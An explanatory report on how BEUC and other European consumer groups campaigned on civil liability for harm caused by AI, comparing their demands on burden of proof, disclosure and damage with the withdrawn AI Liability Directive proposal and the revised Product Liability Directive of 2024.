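# European consumer organisations on liability for harm caused by AI: BEUC, its members and the two EU directives

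## What consumer groups asked for before the 2022 proposals

Civil liability is the part of private law that covers when one party must compensate another for harm. In the European Union, most of it is national law. The main exception is Directive 85/374/EEC (the 1985 directive), which made producers in every member state liable for harm caused by defective products. From 2020, while the EU was preparing its rules for artificial intelligence, consumer organisations campaigned to make compensation easier to obtain when an AI system injures people or causes them financial loss. Their campaign came to focus on two directives. The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The revised Product Liability Directive became law in 2024 and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

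The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC, after its French name) is a Brussels-based federation of national consumer groups. Its members include Which? in Britain, Consumentenbond in the Netherlands and Altroconsumo in Italy, all known for testing products. The German member, Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband (vzbv), is itself a federation of consumer advice centres and consumer associations, according to the imprint of its *Position Paper on AI Liability* (2022). Both BEUC and vzbv lobby for consumers in general. An EU grant pays part of BEUC's costs, and vzbv appears in the German parliament's lobby register.

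### What a claimant has to prove

BEUC's *Product Liability 2.0*, a position paper of 7 May 2020 that set out nine groups of demands, gives the example of a faulty smoke detector. Suppose a connected detector loses its network link, stays silent, and a kitchen burns. In a fault-based claim under ordinary national law, the owner would have to prove the damage, a breach of duty by the maker (such as careless design), and that the breach caused the damage. Under the 1985 directive, the owner need not prove carelessness, only that the detector was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect. The owner carries the burden of proof in both cases, and so loses if the court remains undecided on any element.

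Lawmakers can make this task easier in four ways, and much of the later dispute is about the differences between them. The mildest is disclosure of evidence, in which a court orders the maker to hand over logs and test reports, but the owner must still use them to prove every element of the claim.

A rebuttable presumption makes one element of a claim easier to prove. Once the owner proves a fact that is easier to establish, such as the detector's failure to meet a mandatory safety rule, the court presumes the defect unless the maker disproves it. The owner still has to prove the damage, and also causation unless the presumption extends to it.

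With a reversed burden of proof, the owner does not have to prove any such intermediate fact first. The maker must prove that the detector was sound, and loses if nobody can tell whether it was. The owner must still prove whatever the reversal does not cover, which in practice always includes the damage.

Under strict liability, a maker is liable even if it took every possible care. The consumer must still prove damage and causation and, under product liability law, a defect. A claim can therefore fail for lack of proof even though liability is strict. This was BEUC's central complaint about the 1985 directive.

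### The 1985 directive and two figures from 2018

The European Commission (2018) had reviewed the directive and concluded that it "continues to be an adequate tool". BEUC disagreed on almost every clause. The directive covered "movables", essentially tangible goods, so it was unclear whether software sold on its own counted as a product. It defined defects in terms of physical safety, so a watch that leaked its wearer's personal data might not count as defective. Courts judged a product as it was on the day it entered circulation, although makers of digital goods keep changing them through updates for years. BEUC had some evidence that security flaws were common. Its Belgian member Test Achats fitted a house with 19 smart devices in 2018, and two ethical hackers found more than half of them vulnerable within five days.

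BEUC relied on two numbers to support its claim that the directive failed people in court, and it repeated them in 2020, 2021 and 2022. Both come from the staff evaluation that the European Commission published alongside its 2018 report.

One cited figure is that failure to prove the defect, or its link to the damage, accounted for 53% of rejected claims. This matches the data collected by consultants working for the Commission, who found 798 product liability claims in national courts between 2000 and 2016. Of these, 476 (about three in five) succeeded. Among the roughly 320 rejected, 102 (32%) failed because the claimant could not prove the defect and 67 (21%) because the claimant could not prove the causal link. As a share of all 798 claims, about one in five failed for lack of proof. That share probably understates how hard proof is to obtain, since people who can see that they have none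 seldom sue.

The Commission also warned that its data "may be incomplete and not fully reliable". For example, the French databases left out first-instance judgments, and many settlements were confidential. Raw materials, medicines and vehicles made up half the cases. The consultants found only one claim over lost data alone, a Bulgarian claim for about €800 after an external hard disk failed. The claimant could not prove that the files had ever been on the disk, or what their loss had cost. Reversing the burden of proof for defect and causation would not have helped, because the claimant could not prove the damage. The 53% figure therefore shows that proof was the most common obstacle for the products of 2000 to 2016. It is reasonable to infer from AI's opacity that it would make proof harder, but the Commission said in 2018 that it had too little information on new technologies to draw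 robust conclusions.

The other number, on property damage, is weaker. The directive allowed claims for such damage only above €500, and according to the evaluation "in four out of five cases" people claimed nothing because their damage fell below that threshold. The Commission attributed this to "the information obtained" and gave neither a sample nor a method. It is unclear even what counted as a case. BEUC's 2020 paper quoted the sentence with the words "according to the information obtained", but its 2021 and 2022 papers left them out.

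BEUC's opposition to the threshold can be justified without the statistic, because member states apply the €500 differently. Some treat it as a minimum level of damage, so a consumer with €600 of damage could recover the full €600. Others, including Germany, France, Spain and the Netherlands, treat it as a deductible, so the same consumer could recover only €100. That difference is hard to defend in a law meant to harmonise national rules.

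In its *Inception Impact Assessment on Civil Liability*, feedback to the Commission dated 22 July 2021 (BEUC cites it as August), BEUC also took the small number of claims, 798 in seventeen years, to mean that the directive was of little use to consumers. That conclusion goes too far, because the Commission thought the count too low and noted that parties settled more disputes by negotiation than in court. It suggested that producers might settle because they feared the directive.

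### Who should have to explain the accident

BEUC most wanted the burden of proof reversed for both defect and causation. In its 2020 paper it wrote that proving "the existence of damage resulting from a product" should be enough. Damage "resulting from" a product already implies causation, so presumably the consumer would show that the product was involved in the accident, and the producer would then have to show that the product had no defect or that something else caused the damage. BEUC also wanted the law to treat a self-learning product as defective whenever its unintended behaviour caused harm, which, combined with the reversed burden, would have left producers of such products few defences.

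BEUC took its main justification for reversing the burden of proof from *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), a report by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, whose independent members the Commission had appointed. The report argued that a reversal was justified because victims may face unreasonable difficulty or cost in showing what went wrong inside an opaque system, while the producer can often find out easily.

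BEUC's *Adapting Civil Liability Rules to the New Digital Technologies*, written in January 2022 for a Commission consultation, argues that ordering producers to disclose their files is not enough, because consumers lack the skill to interpret technical data and traders may plead trade secrets to avoid handing it over. Both problems make proceedings longer and more expensive. BEUC also considered presumptions insufficient, since a consumer may still fail to substantiate the claim.

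Consumers who lack the technical skill can hire an expert, so the obstacle is really money. The Commission's evaluation put court fees alone at anywhere from under €200 to over €1,000 depending on the country, and paying for an analysis of an algorithm as well makes no sense when the claim is for the price of a vacuum cleaner. BEUC's objection to disclosure therefore seems right for small claims. It is weaker for serious injuries, where the sums justify an expert and a judge can order disclosure while protecting trade secrets. But if even the producer cannot reconstruct why a system acted as it did, the producer's superior knowledge no longer justifies reversing the burden of proof. The argument would then have to be that producers should bear unexplained losses because they profit from the product or can insure against them. That is a respectable position, but BEUC mostly argued from access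 to information.

The EU's Court of Justice had already made it somewhat easier for claimants to prove their case. It let courts treat a pacemaker as defective because others of the same production series had a potential defect, and let them rely on "serious, specific and consistent" circumstantial evidence that a vaccine had caused an illness where the science was inconclusive. But in the vaccine case it also held that rules allowing such evidence must not amount to reversing the burden of proof, so what BEUC wanted required new legislation.

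### Which harm, and who pays

In 2020, BEUC asked for compensation for damage to digital assets, including data. It also wanted to abolish the €500 threshold and the €70 million ceiling that states could set for injuries from identical defective items. By January 2022, it wanted compensation for "all harm", material and immaterial, under common rules across the EU. BEUC's example of immaterial damage was data loss, though lawyers more often use the term for pain or distress. The 1985 directive left compensation for pain and distress to national law, so a single European standard would have been a large change.

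BEUC also wanted online marketplaces to pay when the producer could not or would not. The 2020 paper proposed making a marketplace liable as a "supplier" on any of five grounds, including that nobody could identify the producer, that the producer did nothing to remedy the harm, or that the platform had predominant influence over the transaction. The 2021 feedback added the option of treating marketplaces as importers, which would let the injured person claim compensation from them directly. These demands drew on product tests in which 66% of 250 items that BEUC members and a testing partner bought on marketplaces failed EU safety standards. vzbv contributed a survey in which 93% of respondents expected platforms to ensure that sellers met those standards.

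The Commission preferred to deal with goods from outside the EU through an authorised representative, a contact person whom the manufacturer appoints. BEUC replied, convincingly, that the manufacturer can end the appointment at any time and need not give the representative money to pay claims. The tests covered products such as toys, textiles and cosmetics, so they had little to do with AI.

The "development risk" defence frees a producer from liability if it shows that scientific and technical knowledge, when the product went into circulation, did not allow anyone to discover the defect. BEUC wanted to abolish it because digital products change after sale while their makers keep control of them. The Commission found that the defence accounted for only 4% of rejected claims, and that countries that had restricted or dropped it had barely more claims per head. These findings weaken both industry's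 warning that insurance costs would explode without the defence and any suggestion that it was already depriving many victims of compensation. However, a Commission footnote supports BEUC's position by noting that the defence may matter more as more claimants meet the burden of proof. If lawmakers reversed that burden but kept the defence, disputes might shift from whether the claimant had proved the case to whether the defence applied.

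### Parliament's plan for operators

On 20 October 2020 the European Parliament voted 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions, for a liability regime centred on the operator of an AI system rather than its producer. Parliament cannot table EU legislation itself, so it asked the Commission to do so and attached a draft regulation to its resolution, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020). The operator is the person who controls a risk connected with running an AI system and benefits from its operation, much like the owner of a car.

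An annex would list every high-risk system. Operators of these systems would be strictly liable, even if they could prove due diligence, and would have to insure themselves. Compensation would be capped at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage or for significant immaterial harm that led to a verifiable economic loss. Several people harmed by the same operation of a system would share the capped amount.

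For every other AI system, liability would still depend on fault, but the operator would have to prove it was not at fault, for example by showing that it had chosen a suitable system, monitored it and installed the updates. Parliament called this a presumption of fault. In effect, it reversed the burden of proof on fault, because the victim did not first have to prove anything about the operator's conduct. On product liability, Parliament was more cautious than BEUC and asked the Commission only to consider reversing the burden "in clearly defined cases".

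BEUC shared the aim of easier compensation but feared that consumers could themselves count as operators, since someone who owns a robot lawnmower, for example, controls it to some degree and benefits from it. In its 2022 paper BEUC called the notion of operator unclear and insisted that it should cover only professionals. It cited the law professor Christiane Wendehorst, who had argued that private people can hardly be expected to follow changes in the law and adjust their insurance. The wording of the Parliament's draft supports this concern. It defined a frontend operator as "any natural or legal person" with such control, and one recital mentioned operators who are "mere consumers" but only adapted their duties of care. The draft also defined the "affected person" entitled to claim as someone who is not the operator. A consumer who counted as an operator would therefore have owed compensation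 to injured neighbours but been unable to claim under the regulation for their own injury.

### Risk categories and a second regime

Parliament's distinction between high-risk and other systems followed an idea in the Commission's White Paper of February 2020, and BEUC had rejected that idea in May of that year. BEUC argued that sorting products by likely danger makes sense for safety rules, which apply before an accident, but not for liability, which applies afterwards, when the injured person needs compensation however the product was classified. It added that a self-learning product may change so much that its classification no longer fits, that consumers would struggle to work out which rules governed their case, and that national laws would diverge for everything outside the high-risk class. In 2022 it pointed out that a "low-risk" system can also do very serious damage.

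This argument is strong on compensation but less complete on who should pay it. Many legal systems reserve strict liability for unusual dangers such as cars, on the ground that whoever creates the danger should pay for the harm even when blameless, so somebody has to decide which dangers qualify. Parliament's approach also partly corrected for misclassification, because an unlisted system that repeatedly caused serious harm would become subject to strict liability. BEUC itself still needed some categories, since it welcomed compulsory insurance while conceding that this "would require drawing a list" of the products covered.

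Industry also opposed special treatment of AI, but with the opposite aim. *Haftung für Systeme Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2020), by the German digital trade association Bitkom, argued that liability should depend on a device's field of use and typical danger, regardless of the technology inside. The keeper of a car, for example, is liable whether it runs on diesel or electricity. Bitkom concluded that there was no need for a new strict liability regime with compulsory insurance for operators. Unlike BEUC, it accepted danger as a criterion for liability. It also wanted existing law left unchanged, which BEUC thought indefensible.

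BEUC itself preferred an ambitious revision of the 1985 directive, which it believed could solve "many of the problems" with AI. In its view, a separate regime risked overlapping with the directive and confusing the people it was supposed to help. This approach is weak where a bank or insurer merely uses an AI system, because product liability applies to those who make, import or supply a product. BEUC's 2020 paper also noted that the 1985 directive did not cover pure economic loss. A customer who pays too much for insurance because of a faulty risk score has suffered that kind of loss.

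BEUC wrote in January 2022 that if the Commission insisted on a second instrument, the two had to be "closely interlinked" and the professional should bear the burden of proof in any case involving automated decision-making or machine learning. It did not specify whether this burden covered fault, causation or both. The Commission proposed both instruments in September 2022.

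## The AI Liability Directive proposal: why consumer groups called it too weak

The Commission published two texts on 28 September 2022, and the one written specifically for AI was the more cautious. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), known as the AI Liability Directive, would have created no new right to compensation. People would still have sued under national fault-based rules, and each country would have kept its own definitions of fault, causation and damage. The proposal would only have made proof easier, using the two mildest methods: disclosure of evidence and rebuttable presumptions.

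The proposal also depended heavily on the AI Act, the EU's safety regulation for AI systems, which was still a draft. Apart from its bans, the Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, including those that score people for credit. It distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or puts it on the market, from the deployer (called the "user" in the 2022 texts), such as a bank that runs the system.

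### What the proposal would have changed

Under Article 3, a court could order a provider or deployer to hand over evidence about a particular high-risk system that may have caused damage. People could apply before suing, to find out whether they had a case. They first had to ask the company for the evidence and be refused, then give the court enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible. The court could order only what was necessary and proportionate, and had to take trade secrets into account. The company could contest the order. Article 3 did not cover other AI systems, because the AI Act does not make companies keep comparable records about them.

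A company faced no penalty for refusing the initial request. But if a defendant defied a court order to disclose evidence, the court had to presume the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove, unless the defendant showed otherwise. This presumption applied only when the defendant itself defied the order. If a customer sued a bank and a software company outside the lawsuit withheld the records, the customer gained no presumption against the bank.

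Article 4 dealt with causation. When AI is involved, the chain from fault to harm has an extra link: a company's carelessness affects the system's output, and the output then does the damage. Courts would have presumed the link between fault and output on three conditions:

1. The claimant has proved the defendant's fault, or the court has presumed it because the defendant defied a disclosure order. The fault must breach a duty directly intended to prevent the damage that occurred, so a failure to file paperwork with an authority would not help someone with a physical injury.
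2. It is reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the fault influenced the output.
3. The claimant has proved that the output caused the damage.

Only a breach of certain AI Act requirements could meet the first condition in a claim against the provider of a high-risk system. These requirements covered training data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, and corrective action. In a claim against a deployer, the claimant could show that the deployer had ignored the instructions for use or fed the system irrelevant data, and a recital allowed for other duties of care. The presumption did not apply to high-risk systems if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably obtain the evidence and expertise to prove the link. For other AI systems, it applied only if the court considered the link "excessively difficult" to prove. The defendant could rebut the presumption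 in every case.

The presumption could not be used against consumers who merely switched on a product and used it as intended. This partly addressed BEUC's earlier worry that the owner of a robot lawnmower might be held liable as an "operator".

The proposal set minimum rules, so member states could keep or introduce rules more favourable to claimants, including reversed burdens of proof and strict liability. It would also have added the directive to the list of EU laws that consumer organisations can enforce through representative actions, which are lawsuits on behalf of many people.

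### A refused loan under three sets of rules

Suppose a software company trains a loan-scoring system mostly on men's repayment records. A bank using the system refuses a woman a loan, and she borrows elsewhere at an extra cost of €900.

Under the proposal, a loan applicant refused by an AI system would first need to find out that the system had made the decision. Her national law would also have to compensate purely financial loss. If a loan officer had read the system's score and then refused her, the directive would not have helped, because recital 15 excluded damage that follows from a human assessment based on AI advice. The Commission reasoned that causation is no harder to prove than usual in such cases. That is doubtful when the officer just follows the score, because a flaw in the score is as hard to detect as when the system decides alone.

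If the system decided alone, she could ask for the records and, if refused, go to court. She would have little more than a refusal letter and her own finances to show that her claim was plausible. If she obtained the records, she would need an expert to show that the training data did not meet the AI Act's requirements. BEUC objected that companies would write these documents for regulators, so consumers would struggle to understand them. The law professor Philipp Hacker (2022), in *The European AI Liability Directives*, shared this concern and added that claimants must pay for the analysis before they know whether it will reveal anything.

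In *Regulating the future* (2022), a TechCrunch article, the Commission replied that an expert could assist the consumer and that the defendant would bear the cost if the claim was justified, subject to national rules. But the consumer would have to win the case first, and only €900 was at stake.

The presumption would help her only once she had proved the breach and the court had found it likely to have influenced her score. The software company would then have to show that a system trained on balanced data would also have refused her. This would save her the expense of a technical argument about what caused the refusal, but she would already have paid for one to prove the breach.

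She might do worse against the bank. Hacker found a flaw in how Article 4 treats duties that arise after the system has produced its output. If the bank's fault was that no employee checked the refusals, it could immediately rebut the presumption, because the score would have been the same with or without a check. She would need a presumption that the missing check caused her loss, and Article 4 did not contain one.

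If the burden of proof were reversed for both fault and causation, she would have to prove that the system refused her and that the refusal cost her €900. She would then win unless the companies proved that they had taken proper care, or that proper care would not have changed the result.

Under strict liability, the result would depend on what she still had to prove. If proving causation were enough, everyone refused a loan could claim, including people who could never have repaid it. Hacker therefore put credit scoring, insurance pricing and recruitment in a class of "legitimate-harm" models, which disadvantage some people even when they work properly. For these models, Hacker proposed that courts presume fault (or a defect) and causation, and that companies be able to rebut these presumptions with information about training data and fairness tests. This seems the right answer for loans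 and insurance, and is close to what BEUC had asked for in January 2022.

### The lawnmower and the credit score

BEUC's *EU liability rules to be modernised but contain AI services blind spot* (2022), a press release from the day of the proposals, called the rules "too weak for AI-driven services". Ursula Pachl, BEUC's deputy director general, said consumers would be better protected "if a lawnmower shreds their shoes in the garden" than if a credit-scoring system unfairly discriminated against them. The maker of a defective mower would be liable even if it was not at fault, whereas a bank customer would have to prove that the bank was at fault. BEUC thought this would be practically impossible with a "black box" system.

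Philipp Behrendt, a lawyer at Taylor Wessing, told TechCrunch that BEUC seemed to have misunderstood product liability, which would treat products with and without AI alike. But BEUC had complained about AI services. The Commission made the stronger argument that software would itself count as a product under the new product liability rules, even when a company used it to provide a service. However, those rules covered only material damage, such as injury, broken property or lost data, so the woman who paid €900 more for her loan could not have used them.

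A different weakness of the comparison is that BEUC chose discrimination as its example. EU equality directives already cover discrimination by sex and by racial or ethnic origin in access to services. If a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the lender must then prove that it did not discriminate. Hacker notes that the EU's Court of Justice has also held that liability under equality law does not depend on fault. On paper, the woman in the example is therefore at least as well placed, or nearly so, as the mower's owner, who must normally prove a defect.

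In practice, according to Hacker, even the initial facts are often too hard for claimants to gather. In the *Meister* case the Court of Justice held that people who suspect discrimination have no right to see the other side's information, although the other side's refusal to provide any can count against it.

Disclosure under the AI Liability Directive could have filled this gap. Hacker thought Article 3 was open to claims that do not depend on fault, but this is doubtful because Article 2 defines a "claim for damages" as fault-based. Someone relying on equality law might therefore have got neither the disclosure nor the presumption, unless the court treated discrimination itself as a form of fault. The Commission apparently took that view, but the proposal's articles did not settle the point.

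BEUC's comparison works better for people whom those directives do not protect, such as someone refused because of their postcode or an error. BEUC's *Proposal for an AI Liability Directive*, a position paper of 2 May 2023, gives the broader example of an insurer's AI system refusing someone a policy because of "biased or incorrect data". A person refused because of incorrect data generally has no discrimination claim. They may be able to seek compensation under data protection law, but under the proposed directive they would have had to prove fault.

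### vzbv's objections and its demand for strict liability

The German federation vzbv reviewed the proposal article by article in its paper of 28 November 2022. It welcomed the initiative but concluded that consumers would almost never obtain compensation under it. vzbv disliked minimum harmonisation because the 27 member states could end up with different rules, but preferred it to a uniform standard at such a low level because individual countries could at least protect consumers better.

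BEUC was pleased that the proposal did not limit the types of damage. Consumers could claim for immaterial harm such as discrimination wherever national law allowed it, which they could not do under the product liability proposal. BEUC also urged lawmakers to keep the link to collective actions.

Most of vzbv's criticism concerned Article 3. Consumers often cannot tell that an AI system was involved, let alone a high-risk one, especially when it runs in the background. vzbv called the compulsory first request to the company for evidence an unnecessary formality, because the company could refuse without consequences. It accepted that people could show a plausible claim when a robot had visibly malfunctioned and injured someone. But it doubted that they could do so against, for example, an insurer that looks for fraud by analysing faces with software that reads emotions less well in dark-skinned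 people. This is its best argument, because the proposal's main advantage over product liability was that it covered immaterial harm, and those were the cases in which people would find it hardest to show a plausible claim.

vzbv argued that Article 4 suited companies rather than consumers, who could not prove fault without paying for an expert. It proposed keeping the article for business claimants and adding strict liability for consumers. Collective actions weaken the argument about cost, because a consumer organisation could commission one analysis for thousands of refused customers. vzbv welcomed such actions but did not consider how far they might solve the problem.

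vzbv's central demand was strict liability for AI, "especially high-risk" uses, together with mandatory insurance. It argued that liability should apply whenever a system used as intended caused the kind of damage typically expected from it. It compared self-learning systems to animals, which people can only partly control and whose owners are liable when they bite. This reasoning suits vzbv's example of a nursing robot that injures a patient, but not credit scoring, where the typical "damage" is a refusal and many refusals are correct.

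The demand by vzbv also gave risk categories a role in liability, which BEUC had rejected. The two organisations' plans differed, though perhaps only in emphasis, since elsewhere in the paper vzbv asked for strict liability for AI systems in general and criticised limiting disclosure to high-risk ones.

The Austrian Chamber of Labour (AK), which represents employees and works on consumer protection, was even harsher. In *New AI liability proposal doesn't look promising*, its Brussels office, AK Europa, described the rules as "a protection programme for developers and users of AI systems" and wanted the Commission to start again. It expected companies to contest disclosure orders, causing long delays. AK Europa's *AI Liability Directive*, a summary of its position paper, called for "a fundamental revision".

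Both vzbv and AK accused the Commission of ignoring its own public consultation. The Commission had written that respondents other than larger businesses preferred a regime with some strict liability, and vzbv restated this as "all respondents" except those businesses being in favour. But the Commission also reported that most business respondents found strict liability disproportionate. The consultation had only 233 responses, from people and organisations that chose to take part, so it is weak evidence of wider opinion.

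### Why the Commission stopped at presumptions

The European Commission called rebuttable presumptions the "least interventionist tool". It decided against reversing the burden of proof because greater liability risks might hold back innovation and the use of AI, and because businesses had objected. It did not propose strict liability either, citing differences between national legal traditions. It also argued that the AI products most likely to justify such a rule, those that could endanger the public's life, health or property, were not yet widely available. It would reconsider strict liability and compulsory insurance five years after the deadline for national implementation, or about seven years after the directive entered into force.

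These are reasons for caution, but the Commission offered little evidence that a stronger rule would do harm. It estimated that its preferred option would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market in 2025, mainly because companies would face less legal uncertainty and fewer differences between countries. This supports having common rules, although letting countries adopt stricter ones would have weakened the effect. The estimate does not cover the cost of reversing the burden of proof, and a full reversal was not among the three options the Commission compared. vzbv also argued that weaker rules could themselves reduce uptake, because people will not trust a technology for which lawmakers set weaker liability rules than for other products.

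Part of the dispute was about whom people harmed by AI should be compared with. In one passage the European Commission promised them protection equivalent to that of people harmed by "products in general", which would suggest liability without fault. Elsewhere it compared them with people harmed without any AI involved. By that second standard, BEUC's lawnmower comparison is irrelevant, because a customer turned down by a bank clerk rather than an AI system would also have to prove fault. The proposal would then only have had to offset the extra difficulty of proof that AI creates. It probably failed to do even this, because AI can make fault as hard to prove as causation, and the proposal presumed fault only when a defendant defied a court order.

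The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body of employers, unions and civil society groups, supported the proposal in its opinion *Artificial intelligence liability directive* rather than calling for a stronger one. It agreed with minimum harmonisation but wanted clearer definitions because it feared that companies and judges would interpret the rules differently.

Business groups took the opposite side. In *European Commission's proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive (AILD)* (2023), Eurochambres, which represents chambers of commerce, welcomed some harmonisation but warned against disproportionate burdens on developers and disruption to national court procedure. In *Product liability and AI liability directives* (2023), the employers' federation BusinessEurope asked lawmakers to apply strict product liability to AI software only if the AI Act classed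 it as high-risk. People harmed by any other AI software would then have had to prove fault, without the disclosure rights of Article 3. BEUC had opposed risk categories in 2020 because they could lead to this kind of result.

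## The revised Product Liability Directive: what consumer groups gained and did not gain

Consumer groups much preferred the other proposal of September 2022, which kept the no-fault principle of the 1985 directive and extended it to software. In *Necessary system update*, a position paper of 8 December 2022, vzbv welcomed that extension and the end of the €500 threshold. It regretted that the Commission had not reversed the burden of proof or made online marketplaces liable whenever consumers could reach nobody else. In *Revision of the Product Liability Directive*, a position paper of 6 March 2023, BEUC argued that the old law urgently needed adapting to digital technology. BEUC later issued recommendations for the "trilogues", the negotiations in which Parliament, the Council (the member states' governments) and the Commission agree on a final text.

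By then a reversed burden of proof was no longer under negotiation, as neither Parliament nor the Council had adopted it as a position. Commission representatives had defended its absence before Parliament in early 2023, while the Social Democrats and Greens there still wanted it, according to Table.Media's *Product liability* (2023). vzbv's *Recommendations for a consumer-friendly Product Liability Directive (PLD)* (2023), dated 23 October, repeated that "easing the burden of proof is not enough" and then chose the better version of each clause from the competing drafts.

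The negotiators reached a deal on 14 December 2023. In BEUC's *EU to better protect consumers in case defective products cause damage* (2023), published the same day, Ursula Pachl called it "great news" that consumers could claim for harm caused by apps. She said BEUC was "happy to see" the burden of proof eased. The deal became Directive (EU) 2024/2853, signed on 23 October 2024.

### A faulty update, step by step

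One of vzbv's examples concerns a Mrs Smith, whose smart-home system is supposed to raise all the shutters when the smoke detector goes off. During a kitchen fire, the bedroom shutters stay down and she suffers smoke inhalation. The manufacturer blames the installer. Suppose the real cause was an automatic update a week earlier, which also wiped the family photos stored on the system.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product whether it is installed on a device, runs in the cloud or is supplied by subscription. The developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. If a defective update to a smart-home system harms a consumer, and another company wrote the update but the system's manufacturer consented to its supply, the consumer can claim against both companies.

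She must prove her damage. For the injury, she can recover medical costs and lost income, and compensation for pain if her national law allows it. For the photos, she can recover the cost of restoring them, but nothing if she has a free backup. She cannot recover anything for files she also uses for work, or for the smart-home system itself if the update ruined it. None of the directive's presumptions helps to prove damage, so someone who cannot show which files existed will still lose, as the Bulgarian owner of the broken hard disk did under the old law.

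She must also prove a defect, meaning that the system lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect or the law requires. The court considers how the manufacturer presented the product, how the product foreseeably interacts with other devices, and whether it can continue to learn after sale. If the product's purpose is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, the court also considers any failure to do so. According to a recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles), a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. This comes close to BEUC's 2020 demand on self-learning products, although the binding article lists the ability to learn as only one of the circumstances to consider.

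Once a claimant has sued and given the court enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the system's logs. It can also require the manufacturer to compile new documents and present technical material in an understandable form, if the effort is proportionate. These rules apply to every product, whereas the AI Liability Directive would have limited disclosure to high-risk AI. However, she cannot request disclosure before suing to find out whether she has a case, which vzbv regretted. The manufacturer can also ask for evidence that she holds.

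The court must presume a defect in three situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- Mrs Smith shows that the system broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage. A missing log that the law requires is enough.
- She shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The directive's example is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. Shutters that stay down are less clear-cut when an installer may be to blame.

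Once the defect is established, the court presumes causation if such a defect typically causes that kind of damage. Smoke inhalation behind shutters that should have opened probably qualifies.

As a fallback in complex cases where proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, the court must presume the defect, causation or both, provided she shows that they are likely. She might do so by pointing out that the shutters opened in a test before the update and that other customers reported the same failure. She has to argue that proof is too difficult but does not have to prove that it is, and nobody can require her to explain how an AI system works. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance with logs showing that the installer had wired the motor wrongly.

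Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. They cannot use that defence if the defect came from an update they controlled or from their failure to supply a necessary security update. This matters for smart homes, since a test cited by vzbv found 54 vulnerabilities in 16 devices. A hacker's exploitation of such a flaw does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, but a court may reduce compensation if the owner negligently ignored an available update.

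### Why the burden of proof is eased and not reversed

Article 10 requires the claimant to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, and a recital says that the fallback for complex cases is meant to help claimants "while avoiding a reversal of the burden of proof". Suppose the judge thinks there is a 40% chance that the update was faulty. If the burden were reversed, Mrs Smith would win, because the manufacturer has not shown that the update was sound. Under the directive she loses, since 40% is not "likely" on any ordinary reading. At 70% she could lose under the usual standard in many countries, which requires a high degree of probability, but win under the fallback. Courts do not calculate like this, but the difference between the 40% and 70% cases roughly illustrates what consumer groups failed to obtain.

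BEUC had argued against this kind of solution in January 2022, writing that "merely alleviating the burden of proof will not solve this problem" and citing trade secrets, cost and consumers' lack of expertise. The directive addresses expertise and trade secrets reasonably well. A court can demand an understandable explanation, protect secrets by redacting documents or restricting access to them, and presume a defect if the company still refuses.

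The cost objection still applies to small claims, since a claimant may need an expert to show that a hidden software fault is likely. The end of the €500 threshold therefore gives many people a right they cannot afford to use alone. Collective actions may help. vzbv had feared that consumer organisations would lose the power to sue under product liability law because the proposal did not add the new directive to the list of laws they can enforce collectively. But the old directive is on that list, and under Article 21 references to it count as references to the new one.

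BEUC could, without contradiction, welcome a law that improves on the 1985 directive and still want more. But its press release did not mention that its main demand, a reversal of the burden of proof, had failed. That will be hard to undo, because the directive bars member states from adopting stricter product liability rules except where it expressly allows them, so no national parliament can add the reversal for claims under the directive.

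### Demands and results

The table compares the main demands that BEUC and vzbv made between 2020 and 2023 with the final text.

| Subject | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Treat it as a product, whether built in or sold alone | Gained, except for open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity |
| Burden of proof | Make the producer disprove defect and causation | Refused; disclosure and rebuttable presumptions instead |
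| €500 threshold | Abolish it | Gained; states may not cap total liability either |
| Data loss and psychological harm | Compensate both | Gained for private data and medically recognised psychological injury; data leaks stay under data protection law |
| Other immaterial harm | Compensate "all harm" | Mostly refused; pain and suffering only where national law allows |
| Online marketplaces | Make them liable when no other company is within reach; BEUC added further grounds | Partly gained, under narrow conditions |
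| Development risk defence | Abolish it | Refused, though states may exclude it for certain products |
| Time limit | At least 20 years | 10 years, or 25 for injuries that are slow to appear |

Consumers would have lost some of these gains if Parliament's wording had been adopted. Parliament had proposed a new €1,000 threshold for some claims and wanted a court-appointed expert to confirm psychological harm. vzbv opposed both proposals, and neither is in the final directive.

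The directive's rules on marketplaces are weaker than BEUC's announcement suggested. A platform that merely connects buyers and sellers is liable only if an average consumer would think that the platform, or a trader under its control, was supplying the product. Even then, it can avoid liability by naming a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month. A platform that also stores and ships goods can be liable as a "fulfilment service provider", but only if the foreign manufacturer has neither an importer nor an authorised representative in the EU. BEUC warned in 2022 that such a representative may have no money to pay claims, but under the final text, appointing one still shields the fulfilment service provider from liability.

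The development risk defence survived in a narrower form. According to a recital, if the manufacturer continues to update a product, the relevant state of knowledge is that of the whole period in which the product was under the manufacturer's control. But Article 11 joins that period and the moment of sale with "or", so manufacturers will probably argue that the earlier date is enough. vzbv had pointed out that German law already holds drug companies liable for side effects that nobody could have foreseen, so it is hard to believe that abolishing the defence would ruin software companies.

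### Industry's objections

Business groups objected to the same rules on proof. EuroCommerce (2023), which represents retailers, and the technology association DIGITALEUROPE (2023) published a joint industry letter on 20 October criticising a "de facto reversal of the burden of proof". They predicted that small companies would settle unfounded claims and that lawyers and litigation funders would gain more than consumers. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU (AmCham EU) likewise warned in its *Statement on the Product Liability Directive* that companies would settle early to avoid the cost of litigation instead of investigating what had gone wrong.

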